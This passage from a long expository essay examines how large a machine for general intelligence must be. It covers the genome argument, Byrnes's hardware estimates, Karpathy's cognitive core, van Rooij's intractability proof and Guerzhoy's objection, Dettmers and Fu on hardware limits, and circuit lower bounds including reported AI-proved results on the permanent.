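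Go is a less favourable case. McCarthy called the poor play of Go programs a "scandalous weakness" and blamed it on a lack of understanding. Go programs later succeeded through the search and learning that Sutton recommends, and their designers never had to work out how people divide up a Go board. Progress did not depend on finding a method that needs less computation, though one may still exist.

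### What the genome argument proves

"Few components would do" can mean at least three things:

- **A short program.** The instructions for building or running an intelligent machine are brief, however much memory and time it then uses.
- **A small working network.** The finished machine has few components, including those that hold what it has learned.
- **A small network with a large external store.** The part that thinks is small, and it looks up most facts elsewhere.

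The best argument for a short program comes from the human genome. Turing compared a child machine with hereditary material but could not measure that material, because the structure of DNA was unknown until 1953. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so carries 2 bits (binary digits), giving the genome 6 × 10^9 bits, or roughly 750 megabytes. Only part of this concerns the brain. Nobody knows exactly how much, but a tenth would be 75 megabytes, less than Turing allowed for his whole machine.

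A child with this genome and an ordinary upbringing becomes an intelligent adult, so 750 megabytes is enough to specify something that can become intelligent. The genome is too small to hold a wiring diagram of the brain, which has 10^11 neurons and 10^14 synapses by Moravec's figures. Identifying one neuron among 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so listing where each synapse leads would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome must instead contain rules for growing connections and changing them with experience. Von Neumann suspected that the visual brain's behaviour might have no description shorter than its own wiring. Even if he was right about an adult brain, the instructions for growing one are far shorter than its wiring.

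But the recipe needs a cell to carry it out. An egg already contains the machinery that reads DNA, and the resulting proteins fold through chemistry, without further instructions. A programmer would have to write out whatever part of this matters for thinking, so the software could be longer than 750 megabytes. Nobody has measured how much longer, but the addition is probably modest, because much of a cell's chemistry only keeps the cell alive.

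A short program may also need a huge machine. The genome, for example, gives rise to a brain with 10^14 synapses. A page of code could generate every possible program in order of length and test each one for intelligence, but it would run for far longer than the age of the universe. A short program may be hard to find as well. Cotra's evolution anchor, an estimate of the computation evolution's search took, is 10^41 operations.

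Short programs can also produce behaviour that looks hopelessly complicated. Turing had one on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next one. So even if an outward description of human behaviour would fill millions of volumes, the program behind it could be short. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests of abstract reasoning, takes this possibility seriously. An episode of the Y Combinator podcast in 2026 took up whether artificial general intelligence could fit in 10,000 lines of code, and according to Summify's summary Chollet believes it might, with a base of knowledge to work on. (There are limits to how far this can go, since a theorem of Shane Legg's rules out very simple programs that can learn to predict every sequence up to a high level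 of complexity.)

The main reply to the genome argument is that a genome specifies only a learner, and an adult brain holds far more. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that evolution seems to have found the algorithm that does a lifetime's learning, since DNA has no room for the details of every synapse. Karpathy agreed, though he had also pointed out that a zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, so animals inherit some complicated abilities without having to learn them.

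The reply is correct, so 750 megabytes cannot be taken as the size of a working mind. But the program could still be short, because designers need to write only the part that learns. The machine can get the rest from books, conversation and practice, as Turing intended. Whether the working machine can also be small depends on how much an adult has learned.

### Byrnes's gaming computer

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes estimated what hardware an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would need three years after the method for building it had become widely known. The machine had to do science as well as John von Neumann. Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a single gaming computer of January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run it at human speed, and an 85% chance that a gaming computer on sale in 2033 could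 run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

Few people were so optimistic. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a median estimate of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 3,600 times the speed of that card, for what Byrnes considered a much lower standard of intelligence.

Byrnes took the brain's computation as an upper limit and started from Carlsmith's report, which Cotra had also used. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, and each passes on a pulse between 0.1 and 1 times a second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^14 pulses a second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 arithmetic operations for each of these. Byrnes thought 1 was enough, partly because in one model he finds plausible, a neuron's synapses mostly compute "and" and "or". By that count, the brain does at most 10^14 FLOP/s, compared with 8.3 × 10^13 for the graphics card.

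He expected the real requirement to be much lower, because engineers who understood the brain's method would not have to simulate its neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes vastly more work. Byrnes later added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. Home computers running at 25 megahertz could imitate it well enough for people to play the games, but a nearly perfect imitation needed 3,000 megahertz. He would have cut his estimate by a further factor of perhaps 100 for this reason, though he said he had no justification for that number.

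He estimated that the adult cortex stores about 10 gigabytes. He supposed that about a tenth of it holds the sort of material a language model also contains, such as vocabulary, grammar and celebrity gossip. He guessed that GPT-3 would compress to 100 gigabytes and that it held about 100 times as much of this material as any person. That implies about 1 gigabyte for a tenth of the cortex, and 10 gigabytes for all of it. As a check, a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also accumulate about 10 gigabytes.

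This comes to roughly a thousandth of a bit per synapse, which sounds too low. Byrnes's explanation is that synapses do calculations as well as store information, so a fact used in 1,000 different calculations may need 1,000 synapses. For instance, the visual cortex probably has to learn to detect edges separately in each small patch of the visual field, whereas an artificial network can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere.

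In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories. One of them, Kim Peek, had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books nearly word for word, which might take 3 gigabytes or more to store. Byrnes kept his odds the same. But 100 gigabytes would not fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, and the card could read through it only 10 times a second instead of 100.

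Readers of Byrnes's post objected, more seriously, that the amount of information in a brain does not determine the size of an efficient circuit, because compressed information takes extra work to use. One reader argued that a machine needs to keep all 10^14 synaptic values readily accessible, and that moving them in and out of memory would take about 100 such graphics cards. Another, who works on AI chips, put the synaptic values at 68 terabytes and estimated that the machine would need 960 data-centre processors, costing perhaps $50 million.

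Byrnes had answered the point about compression by comparing the brain with GPT-3, which stores its knowledge more compactly. By his figures, the language areas of the brain would perform about 3 × 10^12 operations in the 0.3 seconds that a thought might take. GPT-3 performs only a tenth as many in one step of training. If the brain used its extra synapses to save computation, it should need fewer operations than GPT-3. This assumes that one step of GPT-3 achieves about as much as a human thought, which is very uncertain. Still, in 2023 a company could have bought a machine that met even the highest of these estimates.

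Learning may take more capacity than storing what has been learned. Byrnes conceded in 2024 that he had not distinguished properly between the information a brain uses and the capacity it has. A learner may have to keep track of a huge number of unlikely hypotheses in case the evidence starts to favour one of them, and can discard most of them afterwards. He thought this would explain why developers often get a better small model by training a large one and then compressing it. The researcher known as Davidad estimated that the brain performs about 1,000 operations per synapse per second, compared with Byrnes's estimate of 1, and said his own estimate would be a lot lower without learning and memory. A network that is large enough to think might therefore still be too small to have learned to do so.

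Eliezer Yudkowsky has made a much stronger claim than Byrnes. He suggested that a superintelligent designer could probably fit human-level intelligence into a 286, a processor from 1982, and that human designers might manage it on a home computer from 1995 after a hundred or a thousand years of work. Byrnes knew of no written argument for this. He doubted that a 286 would be enough, because it can address only 16 megabytes of memory, and he suspected that the world is too complicated for anyone to get by on the little knowledge that would fit.

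### Karpathy's cognitive core

If knowledge takes up most of a network, a designer could try storing it elsewhere. Karpathy told Patel that a language model trained on the internet picks up many facts and also develops procedures for solving problems. He wanted to remove most of the facts and keep the procedures, which he called the "cognitive core". He guessed that in 20 years a core with a billion parameters could hold a productive conversation, and that it would recognize when it lacked a fact and look it up.

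The best models of 2025 had around a trillion parameters. Karpathy blamed much of that size on their training data, which he described as mostly garbage. He thought large models use most of their capacity memorising it, and that a model trained on better material could be far smaller. He also thought poor memory helps people think. A language model can memorise a random string after seeing it once or twice, whereas people can't and so have to look for patterns.

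Patel thought a billion was too many. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with 20 billion parameters, was already much better than the original GPT-4, which reportedly had more than a trillion. He asked why, if models could shrink that much in about two years, the core would still need a billion parameters in ten or twenty. Karpathy felt, though he had no calculation to support it, that it should take "at least a billion knobs to do something interesting". He added that the core needs some basic knowledge, because it couldn't think in its head if it had to look everything up.

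This makes thinking hard to separate from knowing. In a post that Willison (2024) quoted, Karpathy wrote that the two are "entangled" in the training data. He added that models would have to get larger before they could get smaller, because it takes a large model to rewrite the data in a better form.

Goedecke notes in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* that models with more parameters have generally been better at everything, including solving problems elegantly and keeping long tasks on track. If those abilities depend on size as knowledge does, a core would lose them along with the facts. But part of Karpathy's idea has experimental support. *VibeThinker-3B* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that comes close to some much larger ones on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers.

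In binary digits, the estimates look like this:

| Estimate | What it counts | Binary digits |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, imitation game | everything the trained machine stores | 10^9 |
| Human genome | instructions for a newborn, body included | 6 × 10^9 |
| Karpathy, cognitive core | a billion parameters at one byte each, with few facts | 8 × 10^9 |
| Byrnes, revised in 2024 | what an adult has learned, compressed | up to 8 × 10^11 |
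| Moravec, brain | one byte for every synapse | 8 × 10^14 |

Much of the range in these estimates comes from counting different things. Moravec's figure for the brain is compatible with the genome figure, and also with Karpathy's if the core can look things up.

The size of that external store also matters. A small network whose store held a ready answer for every possible input history would need 10^90 entries, like Culbertson's robot. Karpathy's core needs only a library of facts, which it must combine into answers itself. Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At roughly four bytes per token, the text would fit on a few hard disks.

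## The view that the required machine is out of reach

James Culbertson wrote that people could build a robot with any behaviour they liked if they had enough cells, small enough cells, and time to assemble them. Failing any one of these conditions can put a machine out of reach, and his own robots already need too many cells. Later arguments mostly concern space and time, and the most ambitious, a proof from 2024, concerns the time needed to find a working design.

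### Bremermann's limit

Hans Bremermann, a Berkeley mathematician who worked on simulated evolution, concluded in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962) that no system, living or artificial, can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass.

To record a bit, a system needs at least two states that differ in energy. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for telling two energies apart, roughly h/E seconds for a difference of E, where h is Planck's constant, so recording a bit faster takes more energy. A mass m has an energy of mc², so it can record at most mc²/h bits per second. For one gram, that is 9 × 10^13 joules divided by 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, or about 1.4 × 10^47 bits per second, slightly less than his round figure.

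By this calculation, a computer with the mass of the Earth could process fewer than 10^93 bits in ten billion years. 309 on-off switches have about that many combinations of settings, so no such computer could try every combination for a much larger number of switches. In 1998, Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved a version of the limit that is four times as high, which allows for two more switches.

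The limit rules out exhaustive search and very little else. The brain-sized network in one version of Cotra's model runs at 10^16 operations per second, and one gram of matter computing at the limit would be more than 10^27 times faster. In under a second, that gram could perform the 10^41 operations that Cotra allowed for the whole of evolution.

Bremermann concluded that more processing alone would never solve problems with vast numbers of possibilities, and that people had to look for tricks. For questions of principle, he thought the computers of 1962 were already about as fast as computers would ever be. He was nearly right about exhaustive search, because a computer a trillion times as fast can search the settings of only 40 more switches.

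### Finding a network and running it

Designing a network is also a search, and it can take far more work than running the finished network. Suppose a robot has 300 on-off receptors and should raise its arm when an odd number of the receptors in a certain group are on. Fewer than 300 two-input gates can do this. But if the designer doesn't know which receptors belong to the group and can only watch another robot that already behaves correctly, the search starts with 2^300 possible groups, or about 10^90, which is far too many to try one by one.

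In this case the designer has a shortcut, because each observation gives one equation about which receptors matter. Slightly more than 300 observations are normally enough, and Gaussian elimination, a standard algebraic method, solves the equations in about 27 million steps. Other rules take just as little computation to run, but nobody knows a quick way to find them. Cryptographers design ciphers to have this property. A phone can encrypt a message in an instant, but someone with any number of samples of its input and output should be unable to work out the key.

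Turing's and Moravec's estimates cover what it takes to run a mind. For a trained network, the equivalent of Culbertson's assembly time is training time. GPT-3 performs about 3.5 × 10^11 operations for each word or piece of a word it produces, while training it took about 10^23, enough to produce hundreds of billions of words. So a machine could be small enough to build and still be out of reach if finding the right settings takes too long.

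### The proof that learning is intractable

Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, thinks the required machine is out of reach. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that thinking is a form of computation, so a machine could in principle do it. But they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread", and they set out to prove that nobody can feasibly produce such a machine by learning from human behaviour.

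They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and free use of every learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The data are pairs, each consisting of a situation s and a behaviour b that a person might show in it, drawn from a distribution D. Each situation is a string of n bits. Of the set B of all possible behaviours, a smaller set B_s counts as human-like in situation s. Dr. Ingenia must find a program of at most K bits that picks a human-like behaviour with a probability of at least

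|B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

The fraction is the success rate of blind guessing. If 4 of 16 possible behaviours are human-like, a guess is right 25% of the time, and the program has to beat 25% by the margin ε(n). The margin can be tiny, and it may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia may also fail on most attempts, because the chance of finding such a program only has to meet the same weak condition.

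A method counts as tractable if the time it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of n. To show that Dr. Ingenia has no tractable method, van Rooij and colleagues use a second problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input consists of sampled n-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1. The task is to decide whether some efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label, or whether no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

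Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance by treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, setting K equal to k, and running the method. They would test the resulting program on fresh samples, repeat the procedure many times, and keep the best program. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, a good program exists and the first case holds. If no program does after enough attempts, the second case almost certainly holds. The extra work is modest, so a fast learning method would give a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance. Under a standard assumption, that problem has no fast solution, so the learning method cannot exist.

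Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any attempt to scale up to situations of human complexity will use an "astronomical" amount of resources, and that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" at best. They apply this to single abilities such as language, reasoning and problem-solving as well as to whole minds. They argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because if the pieces were easy to make and join, the whole would be easy to make too.

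### Which assumption the proof needs

*NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) proves that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, using a conversion between problems that makes random choices. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked by a fast method, and P is the class of problems that a fast method can solve. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Because the conversion is randomised, the proof by van Rooij and colleagues must assume that no fast method, even a randomised one, solves every problem in NP. This is slightly stronger than assuming that P and NP are different. Most computer scientists believe both assumptions, but nobody has proved either.

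The theorem about Dr. Ingenia doesn't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI systems refuted in October 2026. That hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n on-off variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three variables. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with n. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes the refutation in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Hirahara mentions the hypothesis only in connection with earlier results on related problems, and P versus NP remains open, so the theorem stands.

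The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does weaken the inference from "NP-hard" to "requires an astronomical amount of computation". If an NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, the number of steps needed to solve it must grow faster than any fixed power of n, but it could still grow much more slowly than 2^n. When n is 1,000, 2^n is about 10^301 steps, while 2^√n, which also grows faster than any fixed power, is about 3 billion, which a laptop can do in seconds. Nobody has an algorithm that fast for 3-SAT, and the new algorithms don't make NP-hard problems easy in general. But the hypothesis was the usual reason for expecting these problems to take close to exponential time, and without it the theorem doesn't indicate how much computation a situation of any particular size would take.

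Hirahara's hard cases use odd-or-even rules like the robot's, so Gaussian elimination quickly finds a program that predicts all the labels. The hard part is deciding whether a much shorter program would do as well. An odd-or-even rule takes only about n bits to write down, one for each bit of the situation, so an engineer with more memory than that has no trouble with these cases. Language models have vastly more, since a model with a trillion parameters is far longer than any prompt its users give it.

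Dr. Ingenia's problem may be much easier with extra memory, although van Rooij and colleagues treat the extra memory as changing little because the problem is the same with a larger K. Some learning problems are still hard even with plenty of memory, but the known proofs rely on stronger assumptions, such as the security of ciphers. Hirahara describes serious obstacles to proving the same from NP-hardness.

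A designer who works from a table of cases instead of samples has a similar difficulty. Hirahara proved that if the table leaves some cases blank, it is NP-hard to tell whether any circuit of a given size matches the cases that are filled in. McCulloch and Pitts never looked for the smallest network that produces a behaviour, which is generally the hard part. A designer who will accept a larger network can often avoid that search.

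### Guerzhoy's objection

The best-known objection to the proof concerns its data. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that van Rooij and colleagues use D in two ways. D is the distribution of human behaviour when they explain the problem, but in their proof it can be any distribution that an efficient process can produce, because the learning method has to handle whatever samples Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. A method could work well on human behaviour but fail on those other distributions.

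Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labels of the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to test image recognition. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would equally show that no program can feasibly learn to classify these photographs, but a neural network learned to do so in 2012. The proof would also show that learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones is intractable, which is plainly false.

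NP-hardness only describes the worst case. It means that any fast method fails on some distributions, but human behaviour need not be one of them. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. Someone predicting a person's chess moves, for example, can rule out every illegal move in advance. Learning methods are built to favour some patterns over others, and one that favours the patterns in the data can succeed where a blind search would fail. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) describes this as a problem across the whole field, because statistical problems are about typical cases and it is hard to prove them difficult from assumptions about the worst case.

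Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the real difficulty, because they made Dr. Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's in many ways. Guerzhoy replies that they also made the task harder by requiring the method to work on every distribution, so the result does not bound the difficulty of the real problem.

One answer is that D is not completely arbitrary, since an efficient process must be able to produce it. Van Rooij has stressed this restriction, but it still allows countless distributions that look nothing like human behaviour. A more promising answer is that people can follow almost any procedure, so human behaviour may include examples of every kind of rule, including unlearnable ones. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary procedures in their heads. They usually need pen and paper, and the rule becomes much easier to learn if the data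 include what they write down. If the data leave it out, the problem may be hard only in an uninteresting way, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key. Guerzhoy does not claim that the proof can be repaired, and he sees fundamental barriers to proofs in this style. A repaired version would need a precise definition of human-like behaviour and a demonstration that learning this behaviour specifically is hard, and nobody has supplied either.

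In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. If the Earth is a physical system, a physical process has already produced creatures with human-level language. Anyone who thinks producing them is intractable must believe either that P equals NP or that something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This doesn't affect the theorem, because evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour. But van Rooij and colleagues also conclude that making a human-level mind is intractable, and evolution is good evidence against that broader claim. Evolution is weaker evidence that engineers have enough computing power to do the same, since a process can be tractable in the technical sense and still take 10^41 operations.

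The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is itself awkward for van Rooij and colleagues, who had listed problem-solving among the abilities that machines built in the next few decades could not even approximate. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal version of its model Claude found the core of the algorithm with no human input. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that their theorem is about matching human behaviour, and that a system which finds what no human has found is not matching anyone. But the theorem would then bear only on whether a machine will resemble people, not on whether an intelligent machine is within reach. They also write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough, which makes it hard to know what evidence would change their minds.

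### Dettmers and Fu on the limits of hardware

Tim Dettmers, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, has a more practical reason for pessimism. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argues that the debate about artificial general intelligence neglects the physical reality of computation. The numbers used in arithmetic have to travel from memory to the processor. Computer engineers call this the von Neumann bottleneck, after von Neumann's design for early computers, which keeps memory and processor apart. A bigger memory takes up more space, so on average its contents have further to travel. Faster arithmetic doesn't help when the processor has to wait for its data.

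Dettmers also thought that the graphics processors used for AI could improve little further, and that scaling would last only another year or two. In undated comments posted under the name tim_dettmers while he was a PhD student, he had argued that the brain packs its computation far more densely than any classical computer ever will, and runs on about 20 watts. Silicon at that density would overheat, he wrote, and nobody could manufacture it even with perfect cooling.

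If he is right about density, nobody will build a silicon brain that fits inside a skull. Von Neumann wanted a network that small in order to understand the brain, but an intelligent machine can fill a warehouse. Spreading the machine out brings back the problem of moving data, though, so the arguments about density and memory are closely connected.

Dan Fu replied to Dettmers in an essay, and the two debated the question in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). Fu teaches at the University of California, San Diego, and leads work at the company Together AI on kernels, the small programs that control how graphics processors carry out each calculation. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. State-of-the-art training runs often use only about 20% of their processors' arithmetic capacity, and running a finished model often uses less than 10%. Better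 software, and chips and programs designed together, could recover much of the rest. Fu also points out that models appear some time after the hardware that trained them, so the models of late 2025 did not yet show what the newest chips could do, and clusters of more than 100,000 of those chips were still to come.

The figure of 20% supports both men to some extent. It means that training could become up to five times as fast on the same chips. But processors often stand idle while waiting for data, which is the problem Dettmers describes, so part of that fivefold gain may be unachievable. Training with 4-bit numbers, one of the improvements Fu recommends, reduces the wait because a 4-bit number is half as much data to move as an 8-bit one. Even the full fivefold gain could be made only once. At the rate of progress in algorithms that Epoch AI measured, about 200% a year, researchers would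 gain as much from better methods in roughly a year and a half.

AI systems kept improving through 2026, as Fu expected. This counts against any claim that the limit had already been reached, but the second year of Dettmers's forecast is not over.

Dettmers's argument has a larger problem, which another year of results will not fix. The physical constraints on moving data limit what people can build, but they don't determine how much an intelligent machine requires. To conclude that such a machine will not happen, he also needs to show that its minimum requirement is higher than hardware will ever reach, and nobody has established such a minimum.

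The claim that progress will slow is easier to defend than the claim that it faces a permanent barrier. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (2025, updated October 2026) argues that investment in computing power and research on algorithms cannot keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030, so by then either AI will be able to sustain its own progress or progress will start to slow. Slower growth could delay an intelligent machine by years or decades, but would put it out of reach only if growth stopped before hardware and methods were good enough.

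## What theorems say about the smallest sufficient network

Dettmers would need a lower bound to show that an intelligent machine can never be built. A lower bound is a proof that no network smaller than a stated size can do a task. Mathematicians have been proving lower bounds for networks since the 1940s. These bounds are extremely large for almost all possible behaviours, but for nearly every useful behaviour they are only a few gates per input.

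### Universal approximation

The McCulloch–Pitts theorem has a modern counterpart for networks that work with real numbers instead of pulses. The universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and others proved in 1989, starts with any continuous function f of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, and any acceptable error ε greater than zero. For some number N and some choice of parameters, the sum

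g(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_N σ(w_N·x + b_N)

stays within ε of f(x) for every input x. Each term is one neuron. It multiplies the inputs by weights w, adds a constant b, and passes the total through a fixed curve σ, its activation function.

With a single input, the proof can be pictured as a staircase. A very steep S-shaped curve is almost a step, and a sum of such steps can follow any continuous function. Suppose the input runs from 0 to 1. If the function's slope never exceeds 1, the function changes by at most 0.02 while the input changes by 0.02, so about 50 steps keep the staircase within 0.01 of it. If the slope can reach 1,000, the same method needs about 50,000 steps. The theorem covers functions of every steepness, so no single N is enough for all of them, and the proof gives a value of N only for a particular function and error.

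With more inputs, the staircase becomes a grid of cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs, d. *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (Cheng, Wang and Wang, 2026) reports that shallow networks of a standard type usually have about ε^(−d/s) parameters, where ε is the error and s measures how smooth the function is. For 300 inputs, an error of 0.1 and s = 1, that is 10^300 parameters, ignoring constant factors. For s = 10 it is 10^30. Both figures are for the hardest functions of that smoothness. An easy function, such as the average of the 300 inputs, needs only one neuron.

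### Shannon's counting argument

Claude Shannon found in 1949 that most behaviours need enormous networks. He counted contacts in relay circuits, but the argument applies equally to logic gates.

A Boolean function takes n on-off inputs and gives one on-off output. There are 2^n input patterns, and the output can be 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2^(2^n) possible functions. With three inputs, there are 2^8 = 256 functions. With nine, there are 2^512, or about 10^154, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

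Small circuits are much scarcer. Suppose a circuit has s gates with two inputs each. A gate can perform any of 16 operations, and each of its inputs can come from one of the n original inputs or from one of the s gates. That gives at most [16(n + s)²]^s wiring diagrams. Renumbering the gates doesn't change the circuit, so one can divide by s!, the number of ways to order them. When s is much larger than n, the result is about (16e·s)^s, where e is 2.718…, and this equals

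2^(s(log₂ s + 5.4)).

Each circuit computes only one function, so to cover all 2^(2^n) functions, s(log₂ s + 5.4) must be at least 2^n, which makes s roughly 2^n/n. For n = 100 this is 1.3 × 10^28 gates. Circuits of up to that size can compute about 2^(0.988 × 2^100) functions. This is fewer than one in 2^(10^28) of all the functions, because the missing 1.2% is in the exponent.

Oleg Lupanov later showed that about 2^n/n gates are also enough for any function, so the bound is essentially exact. For a typical function, no design could be much smaller than Culbertson's table, which has 2^n central cells.

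A typical function, however, is like one whose outputs were chosen by tossing a coin for each of the 2^n input patterns. It has no structure, and for 100 inputs nobody could write it down. Human brains produce intelligent behaviour with far fewer than 10^28 parts, so intelligent behaviour is not like a typical function.

The same count is more relevant when it covers only the behaviours that might be wanted. If there are 2^B of them, most need at least s gates, where s(log₂ s + 5.4) is about B. Byrnes's revised estimate was that an adult has learned up to 8 × 10^11 bits. If each combination of those bits described a different possible adult, most possible adults would need at least 20 billion gates, including any used for memory. This bound is only as reliable as Byrnes's estimate, and it concerns what the network stores rather than how well it thinks. It is still more than 10^17 times smaller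 than Shannon's figure for 100 inputs.

### Bounds for functions people can name

Shannon's argument shows that most functions are hard, but it doesn't identify a specific one. The easiest lower bound for a particular function is that if it depends on all n inputs, its circuit needs at least n − 1 two-input gates to connect them.

Mathematicians improve on this by removing gates. Suppose that fixing one well-chosen input at 0 or 1 always makes at least three gates redundant and leaves a function of the same type with one fewer input. Repeating this for all n inputs removes at least three gates each time, so the circuit must have had at least about 3n gates. In 2022, Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang used a refined version of this method to prove a record lower bound of about 3.1n gates for a function that a fast program can compute. For 100 inputs, that is roughly 310 gates, while the counting argument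 gives 10^28 for a typical function.

Many functions that people care about look much harder than this. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. With three billion users, there are more than 10^2,200 groups to try. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all, but nobody has proved that there isn't one. A proof that every circuit for this type of problem must grow faster than any fixed power of the size of the friendship network would show that P and NP are different.

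In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich explained part of the difficulty. The usual plan, suggested by Shannon's argument, is to find a property that most functions have and functions with small circuits lack, then show that some useful function has it. But a good cipher is a small circuit whose output passes every quick test for randomness. If such ciphers exist, no property that is quick to test can separate the functions with small circuits from the rest, so this plan fails.

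There are exceptions, and they confirm von Neumann's suspicion that a network drawn from a description in words might not fit into the universe. For example, the answer tables of all functions of 100 inputs can be listed in numerical order. By Shannon's count, no circuit with 10^28 gates can compute some of these functions, and the first such function on the list has just been described briefly and unambiguously. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer published a more natural example in 2002, using a formal language for statements about whole numbers and finite sets of them. A circuit that can tell whether any statement of up to 610 symbols in this language is true needs at least 10^125 gates.

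No human can judge all those statements either. These bounds exist because no computer could evaluate the functions in general, so they don't indicate what it takes to do what people do.

### The permanent

In November 2026, AI systems proved a much stronger bound than 3.1n for an explicit function, the permanent, although in a different kind of circuit. The permanent is similar to the determinant from school algebra. For a 2 × 2 table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n table, the permanent is the sum of the products from every way of choosing n entries with one in each row and column. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them. If the entries are 1 where a worker can do a job and 0 elsewhere, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job they can do.

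A 20 × 20 table has 2.4 × 10^18 such products. The minus signs in the determinant allow shortcuts that reduce the work to a fixed power of n. In the late 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that no comparable shortcut exists for computing the permanent with arithmetic circuits. The gates in these circuits add or multiply numbers or other quantities instead of handling single bits. His conjecture is known as VP ≠ VNP. VP contains the families of formulas that arithmetic circuits of modest size can compute, and VNP is a collection that includes all of VP and the permanent.

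Anthropic released a proof on 23 November, and OpenAI released another later that day. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow explains Anthropic's result that an arithmetic circuit for the permanent of an n × n table needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) gates, for some constant c, once n is large enough. This number grows faster than any fixed power of n. According to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 新智元, nobody had proved a lower bound above roughly n² log n in more than forty years. Since the table has n² entries, the old bound was about log n gates per input, or roughly 7 for a 100 × 100 table if the logarithm is in base two.

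The new bound grows faster than any polynomial, but it is weak for tables of ordinary size. It can be written as n^(c(log n)^(1/3)), where the exponent rises very slowly. If c were 1 and the logarithm were in base two, the bound for a 100 × 100 table would be about 5,800 gates, fewer than the table has entries, and the exponent would not reach 10 until n was 2^1000. Aaronson (2026) points out in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the best known circuits have about 2^n gates. The number of gates the permanent needs could therefore lie almost anywhere in a huge range.

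The bound does not carry over to logic gates. An arithmetic circuit can only add and multiply numbers and has to be right for all of them, whereas a logic circuit can look at a number's digits and treat different cases differently. Fortnow warns that arithmetic circuits could be much weaker for this reason. Even for arithmetic circuits, the result depends on what the gates do. In a number system where 1 + 1 = 0, adding and subtracting are the same operation, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. Scott Aaronson put the probability that P and NP are different at 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and raised it to only 96% after the proofs.

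A second result from the same week concerns matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computation in neural networks. Multiplying two n × n matrices (tables of numbers) by the school method takes about n³ multiplications. OpenAI had found a method in October that takes about n^2.25 steps, and in November it proved that no arithmetic circuit can achieve a lower exponent. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) says its writer had not even considered that 2.25 might be proved optimal. The bound limits how far better algorithms can speed up a network built on matrix multiplication. It would limit intelligent machines in general only if all of them had to multiply matrices.

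### Depth and the choice of component

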